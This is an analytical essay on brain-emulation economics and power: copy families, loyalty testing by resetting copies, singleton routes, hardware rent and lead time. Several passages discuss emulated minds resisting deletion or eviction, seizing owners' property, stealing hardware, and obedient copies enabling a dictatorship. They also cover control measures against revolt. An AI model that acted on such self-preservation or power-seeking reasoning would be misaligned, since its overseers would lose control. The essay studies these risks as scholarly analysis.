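The owner saves an upload's state, then runs copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations while monitoring the software's internal activity. Every later copy starts from the same state, so whatever the owner learns about its loyalties applies to the whole workforce when it begins work. Experience could then change the copies, so each one agrees to be deleted after a limited time, before its values can change much, and a fresh copy replaces it.

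Most people would refuse to live like this, but the owner may need only one volunteer with the right skills. Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. Someone who thinks she survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. Shulman admits, though, that the survey asked about a person's future self, and a deleted copy's replacement is more like a sibling. Others might accept deletion for a cause, just as a soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies carried on her projects.

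An owner with such copies could teach thousands of them the same subject in different ways, build the next saved state from the best performers and delete the rest. Copies who resisted deletion would hinder this process. Since hardware goes to the highest bidder, even a modest gain in productivity would let one family of copies outbid the others. Shulman expects superorganisms to make up most of the upload population in an unregulated market.

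### From loyal copies to a singleton

Shulman describes a route to a singleton by dominance that begins inside one country. Copies of an upload in a single tested state could fill the country's army, civil service and police with people who hold the same views and never drift from them. There might even be one copy to watch each resident. In the United States, which has about 340 million people, that would take 3.4 billion H100-equivalents at ten per upload, more than a hundred times the world's stock in mid-2026. Shulman thinks a government could use such a force to ban dangerous weapons, uphold a liberal constitution, or create a permanent dictatorship.

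If upload economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms could soon have a larger economy than all those that didn't, and might disarm them. It might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to the retaliation. Ordinary people would find that loss appalling, but members of a superorganism might not mind, because new hardware would soon run replacements for the lost copies.

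That example requires a country that has almost no human citizens but enough surviving industry to build the new hardware. Doubling every few weeks is also much faster than the year or two that data on existing industries support. Slower doubling would give other countries more time to copy the leader or stop it.

In Shulman's other route to a singleton, rival states staffed by different copy families sign a treaty, so no state has to win. Joint inspection teams work inside a program whose code both sides can read. Each inspector can raise the alarm independently, and all messages are short and public so that nobody can hide signals in them. The inspectors are regularly reset to a saved state so that they can't carry military secrets home. A singleton formed this way would have several founding families, and the first upload need not belong to any of them.

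### What shared values can't do

In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that the parts of one brain share aims more closely than the members of a family or a species, and that teams hold together better than nations. He takes this as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a group of uploads could restore its members to an earlier saved state, which no firm or nation has ever been able to do.

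His point about coordination is harder to answer. Copies can want the same things and still disagree about how to get them, or not know what the others are doing, so even a million loyal copies would need managers and budgets. And as a reader of Hanson's post pointed out, shared values won't make any copy sacrifice herself if those values put the individual first.

Specialisation causes more trouble, because copies in different jobs learn different things and nobody may know how to merge what they have learned into one mind. An owner who keeps resetting every copy to the same saved state gets a workforce of generalists, each worse at her job than a specialist would be. Hanson thinks such a workforce would also innovate much less.

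The owner could keep a separate saved state for each job. Shulman suggests something close to this, with copies saving new states after training. Suppose 2 million copies fill 500 kinds of job, and the owner updates each job's saved state four times a year after testing it on 1,000 copies for a day. That uses 2 million copy-days a year out of 730 million, or about 0.3 per cent. These numbers are invented, but testing should take up little of the copies' time because the amount needed doesn't grow with the number of copies who start from each state. It is less certain that the tests would be reliable. The 500 separately trained states could drift in different directions, and any fault that the tests missed would appear in about 4,000 copies at once.

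Hanson also doubts that an owner could make people much more loyal without losing something else, perhaps mental agility, because evolution has long fitted human minds for loyal teams. He thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of Shulman's gains anyway. A mind can agree, before it is copied, that the copy will start life with certain resources and end its life when it can no longer pay. The copy could do a short task on those terms without any devotion to its family. Families would already need property law to stop other families from robbing or enslaving them, and applying it among their own copies would add little cost.

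He grants that all the workers in one line of business may be copies of one intensively trained upload, and that these copies will find it a bit easier to cooperate. He therefore expects organisations somewhat larger than today's, but none the size of a civilisation.

For a firm that sells legal work, Hanson has the better argument, because contracts cost less than securing the copies' devotion. But contracts depend on courts to enforce them, and no court would enforce a contract to carry out a coup or a war. A project that wanted power could also accept some inefficiency, since its copies would need to stay united only until it won. In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky published, Shulman adds that the copies would know what was at stake, and could settle disagreements by vote and force the losers to comply.

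### When the copies are no longer needed

The same book contains an exchange about a harder test of loyalty. In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman imagines a Google server farm running millions of programmers, all copies of one woman called Alice. Google adopts a new programming language. Copies of a man called Bob, who know the language, offer to do the work for less, and the Alices can no longer pay for their hardware. They know that Google is about to switch them off, and they have numbers, technical skill and potential allies in every other family of copies that expects the same fate.

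Shulman concludes that the owners of capital will lose it unless somebody can make the uploads obey, either by force or by shaping their motives. But he argues that if that much control is possible, somebody could also use obedient uploads to create a singleton.

Hanson replied in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that people with ordinary personalities have accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of the elderly in many poor societies, most of which weren't totalitarian. He also listed ways to prevent revolts. Lenders could fit the hardware with devices that track and disable it. They could introduce new versions slowly, scatter copies whose skills will expire at the same time, and train each family in several trades. They could choose minds that had never revolted, even in simulated trials. Or other copies of the same person could own the hardware and shut it off themselves.

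Lenders might also have to promise the copies a retirement in a slow virtual world, which could be cheap. If a working copy costs $20 an hour to run, a retired copy running at a thousandth of normal speed would cost two cents an hour, or about $175 a year, plus storage. Hanson expected that societies that could do without such promises would have a competitive advantage.

Shulman agreed that these methods could work, and said this was his point. He asked how likely a secret government project with a six-month lead would be to use them to establish a singleton. Hanson gave no probability, but answered that the power to repossess hardware and check a worker's record is far less than a world dictatorship would need.

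Shulman is right that the owners' wealth depends on some form of control, and Hanson is right that fairly ordinary debt collection might be enough. How far Shulman's second step follows depends on the method of control. Scattering the copies and giving them different trades controls them by keeping them from acting together, so it would not help anyone who wants a united army. But a lender who could reliably pick out minds that never revolt would have the method a dictator needs to build one.

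In his Econlib review of Hanson's book, Caplan expects employers to copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint, so the human owners would stay rich and in charge. But if uploads were as human as Hanson assumes, Caplan thinks the owners should worry. Fast uploads would live through millennia in one calendar year. If each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a year would be about 40 per cent. That result implies around a hundred generations a year, each deciding independently, and the 0.5 per cent is made up. Copies replaced with fresh ones after a day would have little time to organise anything. Hanson commented below the review that control isn't always easy, and that shareholders, for example, have little control over public companies.

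### Falling wages and rising rents

Copies could do most of the work and own almost nothing, even if they were peaceful. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson divides the competitive wage into the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two good uploads to compete for the job. If training one upload cost $10 million and 2 million copies shared her skills, each copy's share of that cost would be $5. Almost all the rest of each copy's wage would go to hardware and electricity.

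In the earlier example of an upload that runs on ten chips, copying stops when the wage is $30 an hour and each chip rents for $3 an hour. If 2 million copies each worked 8,000 hours a year, they would fill 20 million chips, earn $480 billion and pay all of it in rent. A chip that costs $30,000 and lasts five years costs its owner about 75 cents per working hour, plus 14 cents for electricity. Before the cost of buildings and interest, the hardware owners would keep about $340 billion a year.

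The owners would get that windfall only while chips were scarce. As factories caught up with demand, competition would push the rent towards 89 cents and the wage towards $8.90, so most of the gain would pass to whoever bought the copies' work, and some to power companies. In *The Age of Em*, uploads spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, whereas electricity is a small part of the cost of running today's chips.

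The bioethicist James Hughes challenged Hanson about inequality in an email debate, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007). Hanson answered that his scenario was consistent with either high or low concentration of capital. Hughes was also troubled by the question of whether to treat a copy family as one very rich individual or as a great many very poor ones.

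### How a family or its owner could keep the surplus

A family of copies would make much more money if it limited its own numbers. Suppose each copy costs $10 an hour to run, and the hourly wage starts at $60 and falls by $15 with every million copies. If anyone can make another copy, copying continues until there are 3.3 million and the wage equals the cost. If the family stops at half that number, the wage stays at $35 and each copy earns $25 an hour more than she costs. If each copy works 8,000 hours a year, the family's annual profit would be about $330 billion.

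A family with savings has a simpler reason to stay small. Broderick quotes Hanson's remark that an upload who limits her copying could turn her savings into a fortune and leave her few descendants very rich. Shulman notes in the 2008 debate that uploads would earn no better return on their capital than other investors, so saving alone wouldn't give a family most of the world's wealth.

Limiting the number of copies brings back the problem of loyalty, because at a wage of $35 an hour, any copy who secretly made another would gain a worker who earned $25 an hour more than she cost. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families would centralise the decision to copy instead of leaving it to individual copies. Shulman thinks a superorganism could enforce the limit without courts, whereas patents and copyrights would have to withstand an enormous incentive for piracy. Thieves would need to steal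 only one copy. Hanson thinks some uploads would likely give away copies of themselves, and a rival project's upload could undermine the limit just as much.

If the project owns its hardware, it collects the rent itself, but every other chip owner also gains from higher rents. Google had about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so it would have received only about a quarter of the gains, even if its own upload had caused them.

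The law also decides whether anyone can own the uploads themselves. In 2008 Hanson listed several possibilities, including illegal copies, slaves, free minds who rent their hardware and face eviction, and free minds in debt whose lenders can repossess it. He wrote that his conclusions didn't depend much on which was most common, and he told io9 that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence. That makes sense once copying has pushed wages down that far, but not at the beginning, when a copy might earn $60 an hour and cost $20. Her owner could then take $320,000 a year, and the owner of 1,000 such copies could take $320 million and spend it on more chips. Legal status therefore matters most in the early period, when the first project is trying to pull ahead.

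Laws could also let the copies keep more of what they earn. Hughes proposed collective bargaining and a rule giving uploads at least 30 per cent of their processing time for themselves. Hanson answered that wages could stay far above the cost of running an upload only if governments prevented most copies from existing. He found it hard to imagine regulation raising those wages more than tenfold.

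### A tenant, a company and a state

A free upload who rents her hardware has the weakest claim on the gains. Her copies might fill a profession, but they would owe money to different lenders, compete for the same clients and leave when they could no longer pay. They would become rich only if they agreed to limit their numbers and kept to it. They might do better in politics. Hanson thought in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, and that large copy families would have obvious candidates to represent them. If every copy could vote, a family of 200 million would outnumber the human electorate of almost any country, however little the family owned.

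A company that owned both the upload and the data centres could keep much more. With Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, it could run 500,000 copies at ten chips each. Each copy would earn $480,000 a year, while renting out its ten chips would have brought in about $260,000, so the company would gain roughly $110 billion a year. That would be a huge profit for a company, but only about a thousandth of world output. If a court freed the copies, they could demand the difference as wages, and the company would again earn only the rent on its chips.

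If the law treated the copies as property and the police enforced that law, the company wouldn't need copies who were willing to die for it. It would still need to trust the copies who ran its data centres, because they could refuse to be replaced. Shulman suggested that a chief executive might choose close friends or relatives for scanning and test their loyalty afterwards. A chief executive might also hesitate to sell uploads at all if doing so could overturn the economic system that gave the profits their value.

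A state has the most use for a superorganism. It can pay for its copies out of taxes, so it doesn't matter much if they are less productive than specialists. Hanson's worry about innovation also matters less in police work than in research. At ten chips per copy, American chips could have run 2.2 million copies in mid-2026, or one for every 155 residents. That is too few to give every resident a watcher, but enough to replace many of the officials and officers whose cooperation a government now needs.

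All those copies would come from one mind, or a few, which would be dangerous for the ruler. If the tests had missed a hidden loyalty, every copy would share it, including those who guarded the saved states and decided when to restore them. The ruler could put people outside the copy family in charge of that work, but would then depend on them instead. If the copies were loyal, everyone else would be in danger. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, but a government with enough obedient copies would no longer need their cooperation.

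## How long the first project's lead would last

A government with obedient copies might be secure at home, but other governments and companies would be trying to make uploads too. A one-year lead could be decisive or nearly worthless, depending on how many times the number of copies doubles before a rival succeeds.

### Lead time and doubling time

Suppose two projects start with the same number of copies and both double them every D months, but the second starts L months later. By then the leader has doubled L/D times, so it is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). Its share of all uploads is 2^(L/D) / (1 + 2^(L/D)).

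In the earlier example of a project that spends its copies' wages on chips, D was 5.2 months. A three-month lead would give the first project about 60 per cent of the uploads, and a 12-month lead about 83 per cent. These shares would stay the same as long as both projects grew at the same rate.

The table applies the formula to other doubling times from the earlier examples. All the figures are illustrative.

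| How the copies multiply | Doubling time | Share after a 3-month lead | 12-month lead | 36-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting ten chips per copy at $30 an hour in total | 1 month | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Buying ten chips per copy out of wages | 5.2 months | 60% | 83% | 99% |
| Building new factories | 12 months | 54% | 67% | 89% |
| Buying 30 chips per copy out of wages | 16 months | 53% | 63% | 83% |

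If each upload needed 1,250 chips, the copies would double only every 54 years, and a ten-year lead would give the first project just 53 per cent.

The formula assumes a single rival. If ten rivals all started 12 months late, with a doubling time of 5.2 months, the leader would have five times as many uploads as any one of them but only a third of the total.

It also assumes that the rival starts small. A leader that began with 1,000 copies would have about 5,000 after a year, running on $1.5 billion worth of chips. A rival that raised $3 billion could start with 10,000 copies and be ahead on its first day. As James Miller pointed out in the debate reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, the first firm's cheaper research gives it no advantage in raising money from investors. The leader could borrow too, though, and a rival can catch up by spending more only while there are chips for sale.

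### When the hardware is already full

In the earlier renting example, copies that doubled every month filled 20 million chips in eleven months. If those were all the suitable chips in the world, a rival that arrived a month later would have to outbid the leader for them.

An upload that earns $60 an hour and needs ten chips can pay at most $6 for each chip-hour. If the leader's bidding had already pushed the rent that high, a rival with an equally good upload could match the price but would make no profit. If the rival's upload needed only eight chips, the rival could pay up to $7.50, and the leader's copies would lose their chips as their leases ran out. Filling the available hardware with copies therefore protects the leader only until a rival has a better upload, which is less likely if the leader improves its own software during its lead.

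A leader that owned its chips would have no leases to lose. If it cared only about money, it might still rent them to the better upload for $7 per chip-hour, since its own copies earn only $6, but it would refuse if it wanted power. Yudkowsky touches on this difference in the debate when he notes that several parties can use the same good design, while an AI that has taken over poorly defended computers can keep others out of them.

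### Hanson's account of the race

The fullest argument for a short lead is Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom", a chapter in the same book. Hanson argues that exclusive rights to an upload that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, but that nobody able to direct a trillion dollars would spend it on a project with a 1 per cent chance of success, because too many people who seem clever make wild claims. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their failures what to avoid.

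Eventually one project would make an upload that was clearly sane and cooperative, and the news would attract enormous investment. If there were many ways to emulate a brain, each rival might have to retool before it could copy the one that worked. Hanson can't imagine that many ways, which is partly why he doubts the lead could last much more than a year.

During that year the leader would mostly try to make its upload cheaper, and Hanson thinks it could easily lose its place. Another team might be the first to sell uploads, and a third the first to make them very cheap. Selling uploads would lead to leaks, but he expects the revenue to be too tempting to turn down. Success would also depend on thousands of production details and on good relations with suppliers, distributors and regulators, none of which requires the best neuroscientists. He thinks that, at most, one nation might dominate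 the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

Hanson supports this with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson argues that this happened because useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also notes that humans pulled far ahead of other animals, which could hardly copy human innovations, but that farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because they could learn from one another.

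The estimate of about a year is less secure than the rest of the argument. Suppose fifty groups each have an independent 1 per cent chance of success. There is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, but if one does, the chance that another does too is 23 per cent. A second success is more likely if all fifty are waiting for the same missing fact about neurons. Otherwise, Hanson's close race depends on rivals copying the winner, and they could probably copy software faster than they could scan a brain. At the speeds reported in 2025, imaging a human brain in one year would take 300,000 electron microscopes, so a rival would need either an existing scan or a much faster method.

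### Leads in time and leads in ideas

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from history that even if AI progress was fairly gradual, one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world, a position Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo guessed that a 30-year technological lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, so if progress went ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Selling uploads might shorten the seller's lead even if no secrets leaked.

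In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he retracted a key step because it confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate down a motorway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If most of their acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks.

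An upload project would shorten its own lead if its copies sped up research that everyone can use. Say the leader has made 100 discoveries that its rivals would need a year to make. If it then rents out so many copies that research everywhere goes ten times faster, the rivals could make the same discoveries in about five weeks. The leader could avoid this by keeping its copies in-house, but it would lose the rental income and might fall behind a competitor that rented out copies freely.

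A reader of the review objected that spying and leaking depend on people, who may not speed up as much as research does, so secrets could become easier to keep for long enough. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would offset the shrinking lead.

### Whether uploads differ from other cheap technology

In the comments on his chapter, Hanson said he thought uploads were "not of a type intrinsically more winner-take-all" than almost any technology that displaces competitors by lowering costs, and he challenged his critics to explain why uploads should be an exception. He expected firms and nations to adopt them to make money, as they adopt any cheaper method, whereas he saw nuclear weapons as useful only for war.

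That demand is fair, and the best answer is that uploads can do the work of making more uploads. A firm with a better loom still has to hire people to design and build its next loom, while copies of an engineer could design chips and manage the construction of data centres. When the debaters listed what makes competitors unequal, Yudkowsky included how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams building tools.

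An upload project also has a much larger market than a loom maker. Wages make up roughly half of the world's income, so there would still be work for the copies long after the demand for cloth had been met. These differences make D shorter, or keep it short for longer. They don't give the first project a monopoly, because a rival's copies would multiply in the same way.

Hanson expected self-interest to discourage the rich and powerful from capricious destruction, as he thinks it always has. Shulman replied that rulers usually restrain themselves because they can trade with other people or tax them. If human labour was worth less than the cost of keeping a person alive, rulers would lose that reason, and everyone else would have to rely on their goodwill. Hanson objected that this assumed everyone would behave as if they were in a total war, although wars are rare and becoming rarer.

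### If a government takes the project

Shulman predicts in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that governments would seize the technology. In the comments on Hanson's chapter, he argued that they would do so because uploads could push human wages below subsistence and upset the military balance. He wrote that governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles than knowingly leave such a technology in private hands.

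In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion about AI firms. He said a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with taking other people's. Even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, he noted, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He made an exception for sudden, drastic changes in what resources are worth, which might take a company from 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to 90 per cent. With a large hardware overhang, the first working upload might make chips suddenly far more valuable, though most of the gain would go to whoever already owned them.

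If the state seized the project, the company would lose its lead, but the country's lead could last longer. The state could classify the research, stop the staff from joining foreign rivals and add its own server farms. A project six months ahead of its domestic competitors might be years ahead of any foreign one. Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead of others and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo added that the company and the state might not stay separate, since a company with the right technology could gain control of its government by lobbying.

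A national lead doesn't guarantee domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. One participant in KatjaGrace's discussion thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities early and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its industry, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. Neither could prove their claim, but both were right to ask how much a country can produce before its lead runs out.

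A government that banned uploads would give up its lead. Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, somebody elsewhere would develop uploads.

### Why a few dozen early uploads might keep most jobs

Hanson doubts that one project could stay far ahead, but his 1994 essay explains how a few early copy families could. It might be enough for scanning a new person to cost far more than copying an existing upload, or for hardware to be so cheap that even the earliest uploads ran very fast. The early uploads would then have lower costs, more experience and a proven record.

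Expensive scanning protects the first uploads best in small trades. Suppose the cost of reconstructing a human brain fell a hundredfold from its present $8.6 trillion, to $86 billion. If a newcomer's 2 million copies each worked 40,000 hours over five years, the scan would add only about $1.08 to the cost of each hour. That would matter if wages had fallen to $9 an hour, but at $60 a slightly better worker could make up for it. In a trade with work for only 20,000 copies, the scan would add about $108 an hour, so nobody would scan a new person just for that trade.

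Speed would give the first project a less lasting advantage than it seems, because uploads may eventually stop benefiting from more experience. An upload that ran a hundred times faster than a living brain would gain a century of experience during a one-year lead. Hanson suggests that uploads might reach the limit of what they can learn, or even go mad, after a few hundred or thousand years. If experience stopped helping after 40 years, a latecomer at the same speed could catch up in less than five months. At ten chips for normal speed and $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $7 million for one upload, and her owner could then copy her.

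A good record would take longer to match, because employers and regulators would have to watch the new upload at work. Hanson thinks large numbers of standardised workers would have a special advantage in building a reputation. A client who has been happy with one copy knows roughly what to expect from the next. Hanson also says a family of copies with too little variety of thought might do badly in creative trades, which would leave openings for latecomers.

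### How rivals could catch up

The quickest way to catch up would be to steal a working upload. The file would already contain the small insights that went into making it, but the thief would still need the program that runs it and enough suitable chips. A file of 1,000 terabytes would fit on 34 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, few enough for one person to wheel out of a building. A 10,000-terabyte spiking upload would fill more than 330 drives. Hanson thought uploads might become paranoid about security, because a single stolen copy could be duplicated into millions of slaves, and might prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in.

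Theft of the first upload would hurt its owner but increase the number of copies of the scanned person. Licensing would also increase the number of copies, but the owner would be paid. Copies of the first upload could therefore end up doing most of the world's upload work while the project that made her lost its lead entirely.

A group that already had a stored human brain scan might need only a published rule for how synapses change, but a group without a scan would still have years of work ahead. An engineer who changed jobs could bring many small, unpublished practical lessons, but her new employer would still need its own microscopes.

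A project that scanned several people at once could keep its own lead while preventing any one family of copies from getting a head start on the others. If a consortium scanned ten people and gave the data to ten companies, no family or company would have a head start. Employers might still prefer copies of one of the ten people for most jobs.

### How the leader could hold them off

The project would only have to keep its secrets for a few doublings. Shulman pointed out in the 2008 debate that companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and armed forces for much longer. How well a project keeps its secrets depends heavily on its staff's sympathies. The Manhattan Project had trouble keeping its atomic bomb secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but it had more success keeping them from the Nazis. An upload project could replace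 many of its staff with copies whose loyalty it had tested, but its large purchases of chips and electricity would be hard to hide.

Patents would probably help less, even though they usually last 20 years. A patent has to explain the invention, and a rival in another country might ignore the patent. Even at home, a lawsuit could take two years, long enough for a rival that doubled every 5.2 months to grow 24-fold. The project could do without patents if it kept its upload to itself, and Yudkowsky noted in the debate that many software companies already sell a service while keeping their code private.

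Exclusive equipment would be a stronger barrier. If the leader had bought most of the world's suitable microscopes, or owned the only factory that could process a whole brain, a rival that knew every detail of the method might still need years to build its own equipment. The leader would also have a good reason to refuse to scan anyone else.

Long leases on chips could have the same effect. A leader only three months ahead could sign three-year leases on most of the available hardware and keep rivals small until those leases ended. It would have to find the money first, and competition authorities would have time to object. It would also have to persuade the chips' owners not to make their own uploads, which might be difficult with an owner like Google.

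### If AI systems already have the chips

Like Hanson's 1994 essay, "Emulations Go Foom" assumes that no other form of machine intelligence exists. That assumption has become much harder to defend, since a full human emulation may still be decades away and AI systems already do paid work such as programming. If AI systems could do most skilled work by the time the first upload arrived, the upload would have to compete with them for chips as well as jobs.

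In the earlier example, an AI system that does a software engineer's work on one H100-equivalent pushes the rent per chip to $28.50 an hour. An upload that needed ten chips to do the same job would cost $285 an hour, and the owner of those chips could run ten AI engineers on them instead.

The real gap would probably be wider. AI chips get most of their advertised speed from circuits that multiply large grids of numbers, and these circuits are of little use for simulating separate neurons. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, roughly a thirtieth of its 8-bit speed. An upload that needed 10^18 operations a second would occupy about 15,000 such chips and cost more than $400,000 an hour at that rent. Better software could greatly reduce both figures, but AI developers would be improving their software too.

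In that world, a three-year lead would hardly help the first upload project more than a three-month lead, because its copies couldn't earn enough to pay for more copies. Whoever owned the chips and the AI systems would already have most of what the first upload might have won. AI systems could also help a second upload project catch up by tracing neurons and designing experiments, although somebody would still have to cut, stain and image the brain.

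A few uploads might still find work with customers who wanted a particular person. A family might pay to run a relative, or a government might want advice from someone it had trusted for years. This demand could keep some expensive uploads running, but it would not give them most of the world's computing power.

The first upload's prospects would be much better if governments banned advanced AI but allowed uploads. Millions of chips would suddenly be idle, and their owners would be looking for new customers. If a ban had idled all the world's AI chips in mid-2026, they could have run about 3 million uploads that used ten chips each, or about 250 uploads of the roadmap's spiking type because of limited memory.

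## When overhang raises the risk of concentration and what could lower it

Enough spare hardware to run three million uploads would greatly help whoever made the first one, but it would be just as useful to the second project, which could rent machines immediately instead of waiting for somebody to build them.

Without an overhang, copies can appear only as fast as new data centres do, and anyone can watch the construction. But hardly anyone except governments and the largest companies could afford to run an upload. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay written with an AI model's help, estimates that one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mainly for their memory. At its central figure of 20,000, running the upload would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year.

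Bostrom described both effects for machine intelligence in general. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, he thought more spare hardware would make a singleton more likely but would also give small projects a better chance. He didn't welcome that second effect, because he expected small projects to care less about safety.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on why the overhang is large. In the earlier example, each upload needed ten chips, and a project that started with 1,000 copies and bought chips with their wages took 4.8 years to fill 20 million chips. Ten times as many chips at the same price would take 6.2 years to fill, giving rivals an extra 17 months to find hardware that the leader hadn't taken. If each upload instead needed only one chip, the overhang ratio would also be ten times larger, but the copies would double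 every 16 days and fill all 20 million chips in about seven and a half months.

Chips usually become plentiful by becoming cheap, and cheaper chips shorten the doubling time, just as an upload that needs less computing power does. A large overhang will therefore tend to speed up the leader. It will also let a rival start with $30,000 of hardware instead of $300,000, which will help greatly if the rival is a few weeks behind but very little if it is two years behind.

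### Four combinations of overhang and ownership

The risk of concentration depends as much on who owns the hardware as on how much of it exists. The table is this report's own analysis, based on the worked examples above. "Little" overhang means existing hardware could run at most a few hundred uploads, and "much" means it could run millions.

| Overhang and owners | How fast the first upload can multiply | Who can refuse it hardware | How easily a rival enters | Likeliest prize |
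|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little, few owners | Over years, as companies build data centres | Any large owner, or its government | Only another large owner or a state can afford to | Most of the upload work, though there is little of it |
| Little, many owners | Slowest, because the project must first gather chips from many sellers on one site | No single owner, though each can hold out for a better price | With great difficulty, for the same reason | None for some years |
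| Much, few owners | In weeks or months if the project owns the chips or has a state behind it; otherwise only as fast as the owners allow | The few owners and their governments | Easily if it owns chips, hardly at all if it doesn't | Most of the wealth, for a chip owner; political control, if a state takes the chips |
| Much, many owners | In months, limited by customers and credit | Nobody, since another owner will rent to it | Easily, once it has an upload or a stolen copy | Most of the upload work, for one copy family |

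The risk of concentration is highest when the overhang is large and the hardware has few owners, because one company or government could then assign millions of chips to copies of a single upload. A few companies already own most of the world's AI compute, but whether the overhang is large depends on how much compute an upload needs.

A large overhang with many owners looks much safer, but only if they control their own machines. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in processor time. They think it would be more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time were easy to steal. A copy family that stole its hardware wouldn't need wages, lenders or customers, so the limits on renting and buying wouldn't slow it down. It could steal most easily from the millions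 of small owners with poor security.

### Whether sooner would be safer

Hanson's 1994 case against delay depends on the difference in cost between scanning a new person and copying an existing upload. The 2026 essay estimates very roughly that imaging one human brain would cost $4 billion, using tissue expansion and fast microscopes, which nobody has yet combined. If the hardware for one copy costs $300,000, scanning a new person costs as much as making 13,000 more copies of an existing upload. If politicians delay uploading for ten years while the computing power that a dollar buys rises by 49 per cent a year, the hardware for a copy would then cost about $5,600, and scanning a new person would cost as much as making 720,000 copies.

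The gap grows that much only if the cost of scanning doesn't fall. If researchers used the ten years to make scans fifty times cheaper, the ratio would be about the same as at the start. Scans might still get that much cheaper under a ban on selling uploads, but not under a ban on the research.

Hanson also expected a delayed change to be more sudden, because the supporting technologies would have had longer to mature, and he thought a sudden change carried more risk of military and social instability. *Why early singularities are softer* similarly argues that after a late AI breakthrough, most societies would be unprepared, the first mover would have a strong advantage, and competitors would be tempted to compromise on safety. Sandberg suggested working harder on scanning and neuroscience so that brain emulation would arrive while hardware still limited it. He admitted that this would fail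 if the neuroscience stalled. Four years later, he and Eckersley still thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, since slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

Part of this argument may no longer hold. If an upload needs only ten chips, the world could already have run about 3 million uploads in mid-2026, and it is too late for hurrying to produce a start limited by hardware. If each upload needs 20,000 chips, the same stock could have run about 1,500. At the electrophysiological level of detail, it could have run six, and hurrying could still produce the gentle start that Sandberg had in mind. The case for hurrying is therefore strongest if brains are hard to compute, but in that case the first upload is likely to take longer whatever anyone does.

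Rushing emulation research could also speed up AI, because brain research can help AI developers even if it never produces an upload. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Shulman, Salamon points out that hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience all contribute to brain-like AI as well as to emulation, but she leaves open which they would speed up more. Bostrom has argued that AI loosely modelled on the brain is less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch. Eth (2017) compares the three and describes brain-like AI as messier than AI designed from scratch.

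The blog post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* prompted a long debate about this danger in its comments. Its author is confident that any project able to make a true human emulation would have had dangerous AI capabilities some time earlier. A commenter agreed about projects with that goal, but defended mapping the brain's wiring. He wants maps of the small, varied groups of neurons behind innate drives such as compassion, because they might help people design AI with better motives. AI developers would be more interested in how the cortex learns, but he thinks thousands of small studies have already revealed most of what a wiring map could show about that. The author replied that people who promise a lot of safety in exchange for a little AI progress have a poor record.

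The danger depends on the size of the programme. The 2026 essay estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, on the assumption that neuroscience will contribute little to AI progress. That estimate comes from an appendix written mostly by the AI model, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily, but it's hard to see how $100 million could make much difference to an industry that spends hundreds of billions a year. A crash programme on the scale of the AI industry could have a much larger effect.

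Institutions also need time. If somebody made an upload in the next few years, copies would already be at work while courts decided whether a copy can own property or owe a debt. A delay would help only if people used it to prepare, and Sandberg doubted that they would. Few organisations have a reason to maintain expensive protections against something that seems unlikely.

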